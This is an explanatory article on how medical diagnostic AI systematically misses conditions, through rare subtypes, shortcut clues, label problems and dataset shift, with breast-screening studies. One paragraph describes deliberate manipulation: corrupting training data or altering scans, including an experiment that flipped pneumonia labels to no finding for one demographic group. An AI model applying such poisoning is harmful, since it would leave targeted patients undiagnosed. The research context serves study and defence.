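# Manipulation of medical diagnosis AI and the risk of systematically overlooked conditions

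## What it means for a diagnostic model to miss a condition systematically

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses information about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a photographed slice of tissue, a heart tracing or a written record, to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. A model misses a condition systematically when it fails repeatedly, and for the same reason, on one disease, one variant of a disease or one group of patients. Such a model can still score well on the usual performance measures, because they are averages over many patients.

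Diagnostic models are in routine use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of authorised medical devices that contain AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put the total at about 1,450 in June. By September, Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614, of which 1,230 were for radiology and none ran on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Not all the listed devices make diagnoses. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, sorted 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common function was measuring things in images. Being on the list also doesn't show that a device improves patient outcomes, since Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*,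 found only three that had been tested for this.

In June 2026, the UK government announced that AI tools for chest X-rays were available in half of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run its public hospitals, and had helped more than 4 million people get a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear (*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*). A month later, an NHS England official said they covered 64 trusts and one in three chest X-rays (Civil Service World, *Healing 'pilotitis'*, 2026). Most of the 4 million people presumably got the all-clear, which is the result a patient wrongly receives when a cancer is missed.

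### From labelled cases to a finding

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary chest X-ray model using a fairly typical set-up. Each of their 26,684 X-rays had a label, the diagnosis treated as the right answer, which recorded whether the lungs contained the kind of opaque patch that pneumonia produces. They used about 70% of the images for training and 10% to check progress, and held back the rest for the final test.

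During training, the model gives each image a score p between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, and the standard penalty for one image is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. The penalty is close to zero when the score and label agree, and it grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite value. The computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty across all the training images. Because the penalty is averaged, a variant found in one diseased patient in twenty initially has only about a twentieth of the influence on what the model learns about the disease.

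This procedure doesn't check whether the labels are correct or specific enough. When Kulkarni and colleagues tried their model on two other collections of X-rays, they merged consolidation, lung opacity and pneumonia into one label and counted uncertain cases as negative. Such choices are common and mostly made for good reasons, but a score computed from the merged label can't show whether a model detects two of the findings and misses the third.

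The model outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as a positive finding. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more sick patients.

### Four ways to use the output

The effect of a miss depends on how the software's output is used. Triage software moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's worklist, so a patient it misses waits with the routine cases, though a person still reads the scan. Software used as a second reader adds its marks after the clinician has formed a view, so a miss leaves that view unchanged. If the software shows its marks from the start of the reading, the clinician may spend less time on unmarked regions. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance for manufacturers, lists the timing of the software's use first among the factors that can change how well clinicians perform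 with it.

The last option is for the model to read alone. If a brief trade-press item is right, this is now happening in one narrow area. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that a European certificate of September 2026 lets software from the company Vara report normal breast-screening examinations in 32 countries with no direct review by a radiologist. If such a system misses something, nobody else is looking for it at that visit.

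FDA guidance also separates software that detects from software that diagnoses. A detection aid marks a place on the image, such as a possible lung nodule, and misses a condition by leaving the region unmarked. A diagnosis aid might also give a probability that the nodule is malignant. It can miss a condition by assigning a low probability to something the clinician has already noticed, which is more persuasive than leaving the region unmarked.

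### The measures

Each patient in a test falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) have the condition and the model flags them, while false negatives (FN) have it but the model misses them. True negatives (TN) do not have the condition and the model does not flag them, while false positives (FP) do not have it but the model flags them.

| Measure | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the model flags | TP/(TP+FN) |
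| False negative rate | Share of patients with the condition whom the model reports as not having it | FN/(FN+TP), or 1 − sensitivity |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the model clears | TN/(TN+FP) |
| False omission rate | Share of cleared patients who in fact have the condition | FN/(FN+TN) |
| AUROC | Probability that a random patient with the condition scores above a random patient without it | P(score with > score without), ties counting half |

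The false negative rate is the share of people with the disease whom the model misses. A person who has received a negative result needs the false omission rate, which is the share of negative results that are wrong. This rate depends on how common the disease is, and where few people are ill, even a poor model's negative results are nearly always right.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks cases, without requiring a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Kulkarni and colleagues report AUROC but don't base their argument on it, because a clinic has to act on a yes or a no. To get a yes or a no, they chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. This rule treats a percentage point of sensitivity as equal to a percentage point of specificity, which few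 doctors would accept for a deadly but treatable disease.

### A miss that the average hides

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 950 with the common form and 50 with a rare form. A diagnostic model at first finds 92% of each group. Later it still finds 92% of the common cases but only 5 of the 50 rare ones.

| | Common form | Rare form | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
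| Found at first | 874 | 46 | 920 |
| Found afterwards | 874 | 5 | 879 |
| Sensitivity afterwards | 92% | 10% | 87.9% |
| False negative rate afterwards | 8% | 90% | 12.1% |

Overall sensitivity is the average of the two groups' sensitivities, weighted by size: 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.879. Missing 90% of rare-form cases therefore lowers overall sensitivity by about four percentage points, from 92% to 87.9%.

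The other measures change even less. If 9,000 people without the disease are added and specificity is 90%, the model clears 8,100 of them. The false omission rate then rises from 80 in 8,180 to 121 in 8,221, or from 1.0% to 1.5%. AUROC is also a weighted average. If it was 0.95 for both forms, and patients with the rare form now get scores no different from healthy people's (an AUROC of 0.5), the overall value is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.93. The 5 patients with the rare form whom the model still finds are consistent with such scores, because at 90% specificity it also flags one in ten healthy people.

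A test on 100 diseased patients could not reliably detect a four-point fall in sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 92%, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/100), or 2.7 points, so results within about 5 points either way are consistent with chance. But the test set would include around five patients with the rare form, and the model would probably miss four or all five of them. A model that truly found 92% of rare-form cases would do that badly only about once in 5,000 tests. Even a small test can therefore contain strong evidence of the failure, provided someone knows which five patients to look at. When the subtypes share one label, nobody knows, a problem that Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

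### Systematic, random and generally weak

A systematic miss is a false negative rate for one condition, subtype or patient group that is far above the model's average and has a common cause. The model in the example also missed 76 patients with the common form, but if random noise such as a blurred image or an awkward angle caused those misses, a repeat scan would catch many of them. A repeat scan does little for a patient with the rare form, because the cause of the miss remains. Every other hospital using the same model will tend to miss the same kind of patient.

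The second half guards against false discoveries. A model that detects 92% of patients with a subtype on average will still miss two or more out of five such patients about one time in twenty. An analyst who inspects twenty subgroups of that size should therefore expect about one of them to look bad by chance.

A generally weak model is a different problem, and possibly a worse one. If sensitivity is 60% for all patients, the model misses far more people with the condition than the one in the example, but the weakness is visible in its overall sensitivity.

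Real models can have both faults. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. AUROC was a respectable 0.86 and specificity was 0.94, but sensitivity was only 0.47, so at its threshold the model missed more than half of cases. When the researchers split the patients by recorded traits such as sex, age, race and X-ray view, sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. When they used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by visual similarity and the model's predictions, sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

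Part of that spread comes from the method. A group that the algorithm assembles partly for its low scores is bound to contain many misses, and the group with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of only 0.02, so the model called nearly everyone in it ill. The low sensitivities are harder to dismiss. The group at 0.10 consisted largely of men with a high body-mass index, although the margin of error was ten points either way. Another group, in which tubes and other support devices were common, had a sensitivity of 0.15, with a margin of error of four points. The researchers could not fully identify what else its members had in common.

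### Hard cases for the definition

Whether an overlooked disease counts as a miss depends on what the model is meant to detect. The FDA guidance allows for a detection aid that looks for a single type of abnormality, so a lung-nodule detector that leaves a broken rib unmarked is working as intended, and its false negative rate for rib fractures is undefined. When software reports an examination as normal, however, it implies that the patient has none of the diseases the examination could reveal, so overlooking an unfamiliar disease is a miss like any other. An intermediate case arises when a hurried reader takes the absence of findings from a narrow tool as an all-clear. This is a failure of use, though the patient's disease is still overlooked.

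A model can also systematically miss subtypes that human readers miss. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip-fracture model with a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% on subtle fractures, which are presumably hard for people too. The definition compares the model with its own average, not with a radiologist, so a miss rate about five times the average, with faintness as the common cause, qualifies or comes close. There is no agreed threshold for how far above average the rate must be. Shared blind spots also matter because a second reader is useful to the extent that it errs on different patients from the first. If the people who labeled the test data overlooked the subtype too, the test counts the model's misses as correct negatives and leaves them out of the miss rate.

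In the remaining case, a hospital deliberately sets a high threshold to reduce false alarms. If this lowers sensitivity from 92% to 80% for both forms of the disease, the hospital has accepted a known loss of sensitivity, and there is no systematic miss. But the loss may be uneven, because the first patients to be missed are those whose scores were just above the old threshold. Overall sensitivity would also be 80% if it were 83% for the common form and 23% for the rare one. The hospital would then have caused a systematic miss without intending to. If AUROC within the rare form is still high, lowering the threshold would allow the model to detect these patients again, but if it is 0.5, no threshold will help.

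### Accident and manipulation

A model can miss a condition systematically without anyone intending it, because a rare form of the condition was scarce in the training data, the model relied on a misleading clue, or the patients and scanners changed after development. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment, and so did worst on the people who still needed the diagnosis. Someone can also cause the failure deliberately, by corrupting the training data or by altering a scan or record when the patient comes in. In an experiment with corrupted training data, Kulkarni and colleagues changed labels from pneumonia to no finding for one group of patients at a time, defined by sex, age or both. The resulting models underdiagnosed pneumonia mainly in the targeted group and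 in groups that resembled it.

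## Rare subtypes and misleading clues in the training data

Ordinary training can cause a model to systematically miss some cases, even without an attacker or a change of hospital or scanner. One cause is hidden stratification, in which the model does badly on an unlabelled subtype because the subtype is rare, faint or often mislabelled. The other is a shortcut, a feature that often appears with the diagnosis in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to miss patients who have the disease but lack the feature.

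Researchers can often tell whether a rare subtype or a misleading clue is causing a model's errors by editing an image. If the model's score falls when they remove the suspected clue but leave the diseased tissue unchanged, the model was using a shortcut. The two causes overlap, because patients without the misleading clue are themselves an unlabelled subtype. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore include misleading clues among their four causes of hidden stratification, along with rarity, inaccurate labels and subtle visible signs.

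### Rare, faint and badly labelled subtypes

A hip-fracture model had an AUROC of 0.994 and an overall sensitivity of 98.1% on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model found all of the moderately displaced fractures, in which the broken ends have moved apart, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. About seven of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the cases.

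Rarity can't be the whole explanation. Subtrochanteric fractures, which are lower down the bone, were even rarer, with 29 cases, yet the model found 95.7% of them. That is only about one miss, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that how visible a fracture is matters as well as the number of cases.

In another experiment, the neglected subtype was common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model on 13,942 cases from MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal. On 714 test cases, the AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was about four times as common as hardware. The labels were probably a large part of the problem, since a radiologist who reviewed the collection found that only 60% of cases with degenerative joint disease had originally been labeled abnormal, compared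 with 92% of those with fractures.

The usual training penalty turns such labels into low scores. If 60% of similar-looking images are labelled 1 and 40% are labelled 0, a score of 0.6 minimises the average penalty. Even a model that fits the labels perfectly will therefore score degenerative joints lower than fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports. They also think that missing degenerative disease would rarely hurt anyone, since it is seldom urgent.

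The neglected group may not be a recognised medical category. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, used an algorithm to sort skin images into seven groups by appearance. An ordinary model's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six groups that contained malignant cases. The groups corresponded poorly to patients' age and sex. The low figures are partly a product of the method, because images that look alike are harder to rank. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, found that failures were concentrated in groups of X-rays with a shared pattern of coarse and fine detail, which hospital records would not list.

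### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

The chest-drain result is much more worrying than the one on worn joints. The model was built using a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. After labelling the test images for drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUROC was still 0.87, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. The 0.77 matters most for an emergency department, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

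A model can also learn to recognise which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The pneumonia label appeared on 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. A model trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

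Even the 0.931 was misleading, because the model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined data. The model was not given hospital names, but the images contained enough information to identify the hospital. A network that the researchers trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right revealed the source, as did most other parts of the image.

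Zech and colleagues then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the split between the hospitals varied. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model's AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the estimates there are imprecise (0.55 to 0.73 for the last figure), but models trained on the four unbalanced sets all did worse there than the model trained on the balanced one.

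COVID-19 models were a more extreme case. Developers in a hurry took their positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind, using 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and taking the negatives from the NIH collection. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

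DeGrave and colleagues tested one suspected clue by swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, leaving the lungs untouched. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose about a millionfold, more than in nearly all of 1,000 swaps of random patches. The models also appeared to use some real signs in the lungs. The researchers warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut if the same clue is present there, as the patients' positioning was in the Spanish data.

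Careful collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. But the old mistake still recurs. In September 2026, *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reported an audit of its own retinal photographs. Every image of diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, came from a source with images 1,024 pixels wide, while the images of the six other categories came from sources with images 512 pixels wide. Image width alone was enough to sort 11,221 of 11,223 images correctly into diabetic retinopathy or not.

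### Newer and larger models

Many recent medical models learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, which contain much more information than yes-or-no labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on collapsed lungs. Five did better when the patient had a drain. The exception, CXR-CLIP, did worse than guessing on collapsed lungs in another dataset (AUROC 0.45), so it had little performance that a shortcut could inflate.

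Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, took one of the five, kept its image-reading part fixed and trained a new final step on the NIH images. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' model. This may be progress, but the comparison is a weak test because either all the patients in a group had drains or none did, so the drain couldn't help the model separate sick from healthy within that group. A single threshold for everyone could still miss more of the patients without drains. The drain labels were also unreliable, since three of the five images the researchers checked by eye showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

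The misleading clue can also be another disease. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease to a normal chest X-ray and checked whether the scores for other diseases changed. They changed in all four models tested, including two foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). Even in Ark+, the model least prone to this, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of that increase was legitimate, because the generator often enlarged the heart even when not prompted to. Still, if a model treats general sickness as evidence for each disease, it will presumably give lower scores to a patient whose only abnormality is an early one.

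General-purpose AI models that accept images have similar problems. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Microsoft Research, 2025) reports that leading models often chose the right answer to medical image questions with the image removed. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, and a panel of 19 physicians graded the answers. The systems tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image and to follow a misleading patient history over what the image showed. The cases were difficult, so the results can't give a failure rate for ordinary patients. But a system that stops early would repeatedly miss a second disease present alongside a more obvious one.

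### Whether more data cures the problem

When a rare subtype has its own label, more data should often keep a model from overlooking it. Developers can collect more examples or give each one more weight in the training penalty, then check the model's performance on that subtype. More data helps somewhat even when the subtype isn't labelled, since ten times as many patients should include ten times as many with the subtype, although its share of the average penalty stays the same.

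Changing how models are trained on the same data can also help. Masroor and colleagues trained models to perform evenly across their appearance-based groups. Their best method achieved an AUROC of 0.87 for the worst-off group by age, sex or skin type, compared with 0.82 for ordinary training, averaged over three image collections.

More data helps less with the other causes. If radiologists routinely leave a finding out of their reports, a larger collection will contain more reports that omit it. Subtle signs also require images sharp enough to show them, and Zech and colleagues note that the common practice of shrinking X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels removes useful findings.

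With shortcuts, everything depends on whether the clue is in the added data as well. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that even a "perfect" model, with no errors on its training data, would reproduce the data's bias. They call a dataset unbiased if

p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A),

where y is the label, x_Z is the part of the image that the disease causes and x_A is the part that reveals which group the patient belongs to. In other words, once the signs of disease are known, the rest of the image should add nothing.

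The pneumonia data fall far short of this condition. Suppose a patient's lungs have an appearance ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia are ten times the starting odds. At Mount Sinai the starting odds were 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, which gives odds of 5.2 and a probability of 84%. At the NIH they were 0.012, which gives odds of 0.12 and a probability of 11%. A threshold of 50% would flag the patient at Mount Sinai and miss a patient at the NIH whose lungs looked the same. Training on more images from the same two hospitals would only make the model learn this difference more exactly.

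A model can reasonably take into account how common a disease is among a hospital's patients, as doctors do. But it is a mistake to rely on a difference in recorded rates that has another cause. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates here probably did, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

Adding data removes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the clue and the disease. Zech and colleagues' balanced training set was no larger than the unbalanced ones, yet the performance gap between the home hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared. Pooling data from both hospitals may also have helped. The model trained on both hospitals' full data scored 0.815 in Indiana, against 0.725 and 0.756 for models trained on one hospital's data, though the margins of error overlap.

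For collapsed lungs, adding data from more hospitals is less promising, because doctors everywhere treat the condition with drains. Developers would need X-rays taken before the drain went in. They could also make artificial examples, as Cooke and colleagues did by adding their edited images to the training data. This improved the AUROC for five of six diseases on outside collections. But each edited image contained only one added disease, which partly created the reverse shortcut, and the resulting model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

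### Which breast cancers current products miss

Breast screening is a good place to study what commercial software misses, because pathologists routinely determine the type of each tumour. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran the product Transpara alongside two radiologists for 15,356 women in Germany. Together the radiologists and the software found 115 cancers.

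| Cancers | Number | Found by software | Found by average radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 115 | 102 | 87 |
| Luminal-A-like (hormone-sensitive, slow-growing) | 59 | 53 | 40 |
| Invasive lobular (often without a distinct lump) | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Triple-negative (aggressive, without the three usual drug targets) | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Invasive tumours up to 1 cm | 39 | 36 | 28 |

The software did better than the average radiologist overall, and much better on lobular cancers. It did poorly on triple-negative cancers, missing four of 12, though at least one of the two radiologists caught each of those four. Even if the software's true miss rate were 11% for every type, it would miss four or more of 12 about one time in 25. Lehnen and colleagues also examined several types, which makes it more likely that one would show such a result by chance, so they seem right to treat the finding as exploratory.

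A larger Korean study of a different product, Lunit Insight MMG, doesn't show the same pattern. According to ecancer's *AI effective at detecting advanced breast cancer but misses some cases*, the software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, 14.5% of triple-negative cancers and 9% of HER2-positive cancers, which have too much of a growth-related protein. Hall's *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* gives the overall miss rate as 14% of 1,097 invasive cancers, so the rate for triple-negative cancers was close to average. Appearance and location seem to have mattered more. Dense breast tissue was a common reason for a miss, and Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* lists location outside the glandular tissue as the second most common, mostly in the fat behind it or under the nipple.

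Results for lobular cancer also vary. *Unique Molecular Alteration of Lobular Breast Cancer*, a 2025 review, cites one study in which software found 80% of 153 lobular cancers and another in which the figure was 96.6%. The result from Germany, where the software found 13 out of 14, may therefore not apply to other products.

Radiologists miss some of the same cancers, but not all. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that Lunit's software missed and at least one radiologist caught with 11 for which the reverse was true. The median size was 9 mm for the software's misses and 21 mm for the radiologists'. This conflicts with the German result, in which the software was better than radiologists at detecting small tumours. However, the samples are tiny, the two studies tested different products, and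 the research team included staff of ScreenPoint, which makes Transpara and competes with Lunit.

The German study counted only cancers that the software or the radiologists found, so it could not reveal those that both missed. Data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, fill part of that gap. Software caught one-third of them, according to RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening*. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women with interval cancers and judged that 41% had shown no sign of cancer at the time. Another 39% had shown a sign that was at least potentially detectable, and the software had marked the right place in a little over half of those.

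## Dataset shift: when patients, scanners or practice change

A model that detects a disease well at first can later start to miss cases, even if nobody has changed the model. This can happen when a hospital replaces a scanner, doctors redefine the disease, or a different group of patients starts coming in for the test.

Let x be the model's input for a patient, such as an image or a record, and let y be whether the patient has the disease. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each combination of input and disease status occurs. Dataset shift is a difference in P(x, y) between the development data and the patients on whom the model is used.

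Sensitivity is P(score > threshold | y = 1), so it depends only on the inputs of patients who count as diseased. A shift can raise the false negative rate if it changes those inputs or changes who counts as diseased. A shift that changes only how many people are ill leaves the false negative rate the same, but changes how often a positive or negative result is correct.

### What can change

A new scanner, resolution or imaging protocol can change the image of the same body. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call this acquisition shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. It can raise or lower the false negative rate. Medical records can shift in a similar way. When American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the number of diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset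 Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models on each year of one hospital's records from 2008 to 2019. They linked the changeover to worse performance, even though they had merged the old and new codes into shared broad chapters. Their models predicted death in hospital rather than a diagnosis, but many diagnostic models use the same codes.

Prevalence can change as well. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) tested a model on data from three sources, in which 46%, 26% and more than 99% of the masses were malignant. In a pure prevalence shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays fixed, so sick patients look the same as before. For a model with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 73%, a rise in prevalence from 1% to 10% increases the false omission rate from 0.1% to 1.2%, but the model still misses 8% of the people who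 are ill. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, describe prevalence shift differently, as leaving P(y | x) unchanged. Except in special cases, this is incompatible with a fixed P(x | y), because by Bayes' rule the same image then implies a different probability of disease when prevalence changes.

The relation between findings and diagnosis can also change. In 2016 international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review, models trained on the old definition perform erratically when researchers judge them by the new one. A patient with failing organs but few signs of inflammation now counts as a case, so a low score that was correct under the old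 definition is now a false negative. A new disease has a similar effect. No chest X-ray collected before late 2019 showed COVID-19, so models trained on those X-rays had not learned what it looks like.

Changes in treatment and testing matter because models learn from what doctors do. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that learns to treat a doctor's order for a lactate test as a warning sign. If the hospital starts ordering the test more routinely, an order becomes a weaker sign of sepsis. This would mostly produce false alarms, but ordering fewer tests would presumably lead to missed cases.

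Finally, the selection of patients can change. Jones and Glocker describe ultrasound referral policies that differ between places, so that patients are scanned at different stages of a disease. If a model is developed where referral is late and used where referral is early, the signs of disease will be fainter and the model will probably miss more cases. Selection also affects the training data. Doctors biopsy skin lesions that look suspicious, so, as Castro and colleagues note, a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels doesn't represent skin lesions in general. It will contain few melanomas that look harmless.

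Real dataset shifts usually combine several changes. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys that did much worse when its developers ran it on new patients without letting it influence care. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same preparation. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney improved AUROC only slightly, which suggests those two differences were not the main cause.

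### How a failure can look like an improvement

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 in diseased patients and 0 in healthy ones, and the model flags scores above 0.6. Its sensitivity is Φ(2 − 0.6) = Φ(1.4), or 92%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a scanner update lowers every score by 1 and the threshold stays at 0.6, sensitivity falls to Φ(1 − 0.6) = Φ(0.4), or 66%.

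The last three rows of the table assume that 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 66% |
| False negative rate | 8% | 34% |
| False alarms among healthy patients | 27% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Patients flagged per 1,000 | 339 | 115 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 27% | 57% |
| Share of all results that are right | 75% | 92% |

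The model now misses more than four times as many patients, yet most of what the staff can see has improved. They get a third as many alerts, and more than half are correct. AUROC stays at 0.92 because it depends only on the gap between the two groups' scores. The difference between a random diseased score and a random healthy score still has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92.

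If the update reaches only one of ten equally busy scanners, overall sensitivity falls from 92% to 89%, and disease is systematically missed more often in patients on that scanner. The loss is larger for faint disease. For a subtype with a mean score of 1, sensitivity falls from 66% to 27%, although the update is the same for every patient.

A model's AUROC can hold steady while its predictions get worse. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) developed a model to predict admissions, not diagnoses, from data on emergency patients in 2016 and 2017, and simulated its use over the next six years. AUROC was 0.860 at first and averaged 0.875 later, while the average daily error in the number of beds the model predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model still ranked patients well, but a given score no longer corresponded to the same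 chance of admission.

### What happened in breast screening

The clearest medical example is a study published in 2023, in which researchers ran a commercial product called Mia on mammograms from 55,916 women screened in north-east Scotland between 2016 and 2019. Mia's makers had not previously evaluated it on the model of mammography machine used there. Its AUROC was 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the regional screening programme had recalled 5.0%.

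The company then used 16,204 of the local examinations to choose a new threshold, which revealed that the AI's recall rate had jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. Information stored with the images showed that the jumps coincided with an update of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall rates rose from between 8% and 13% on the old version to between 24% and 39% on the new one. The AI had not changed, and there was no comparable jump in recalls by the radiologists who were the first to read the same images.

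The error therefore led to too many recalls rather than missed cancers. To correct it, the company set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. This lowered recalls to 13.0% but also reduced sensitivity somewhat. Of the 303 cancers that screening had found in the remaining examinations, the AI flagged 298 at the original threshold and 277 at the new ones, compared with 261 for the first radiologist.

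The two thresholds also show how the same update could have caused misses. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old software throughout the study. If the programme had chosen a single threshold using images from the updated machines and also applied it to the mobile unit, the threshold would have been far too high for the scores of women screened there.

Developers can't easily prevent this by collecting more varied images. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) grouped a collection of 40,204 mammography examinations by software version. One version on an older machine accounted for 45.8% of the examinations. Versions 1.7 and 1.8, the two involved in Scotland, accounted for 1.8% and 2.5%.

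The problem recurred with a newer system. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on examinations of 115,973 women from five English screening services. It would have recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on the older one. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new examinations at 12 London sites, without letting it affect care. They had set the threshold using images from around 2016, but the new examinations were from late 2023. In the early weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After they raised the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. AUROC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data.

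The team had to rely on recall rates because it takes years to learn which women with a negative result had cancer. Choosing a threshold this way is risky. The share of women with cancer was higher in the later weeks than in the early ones, and a team that treats every extra recall as an error could raise the threshold just when more women have cancer. The live part of the study included only 73 cancers, too few to measure a moderate change in missed cancers.

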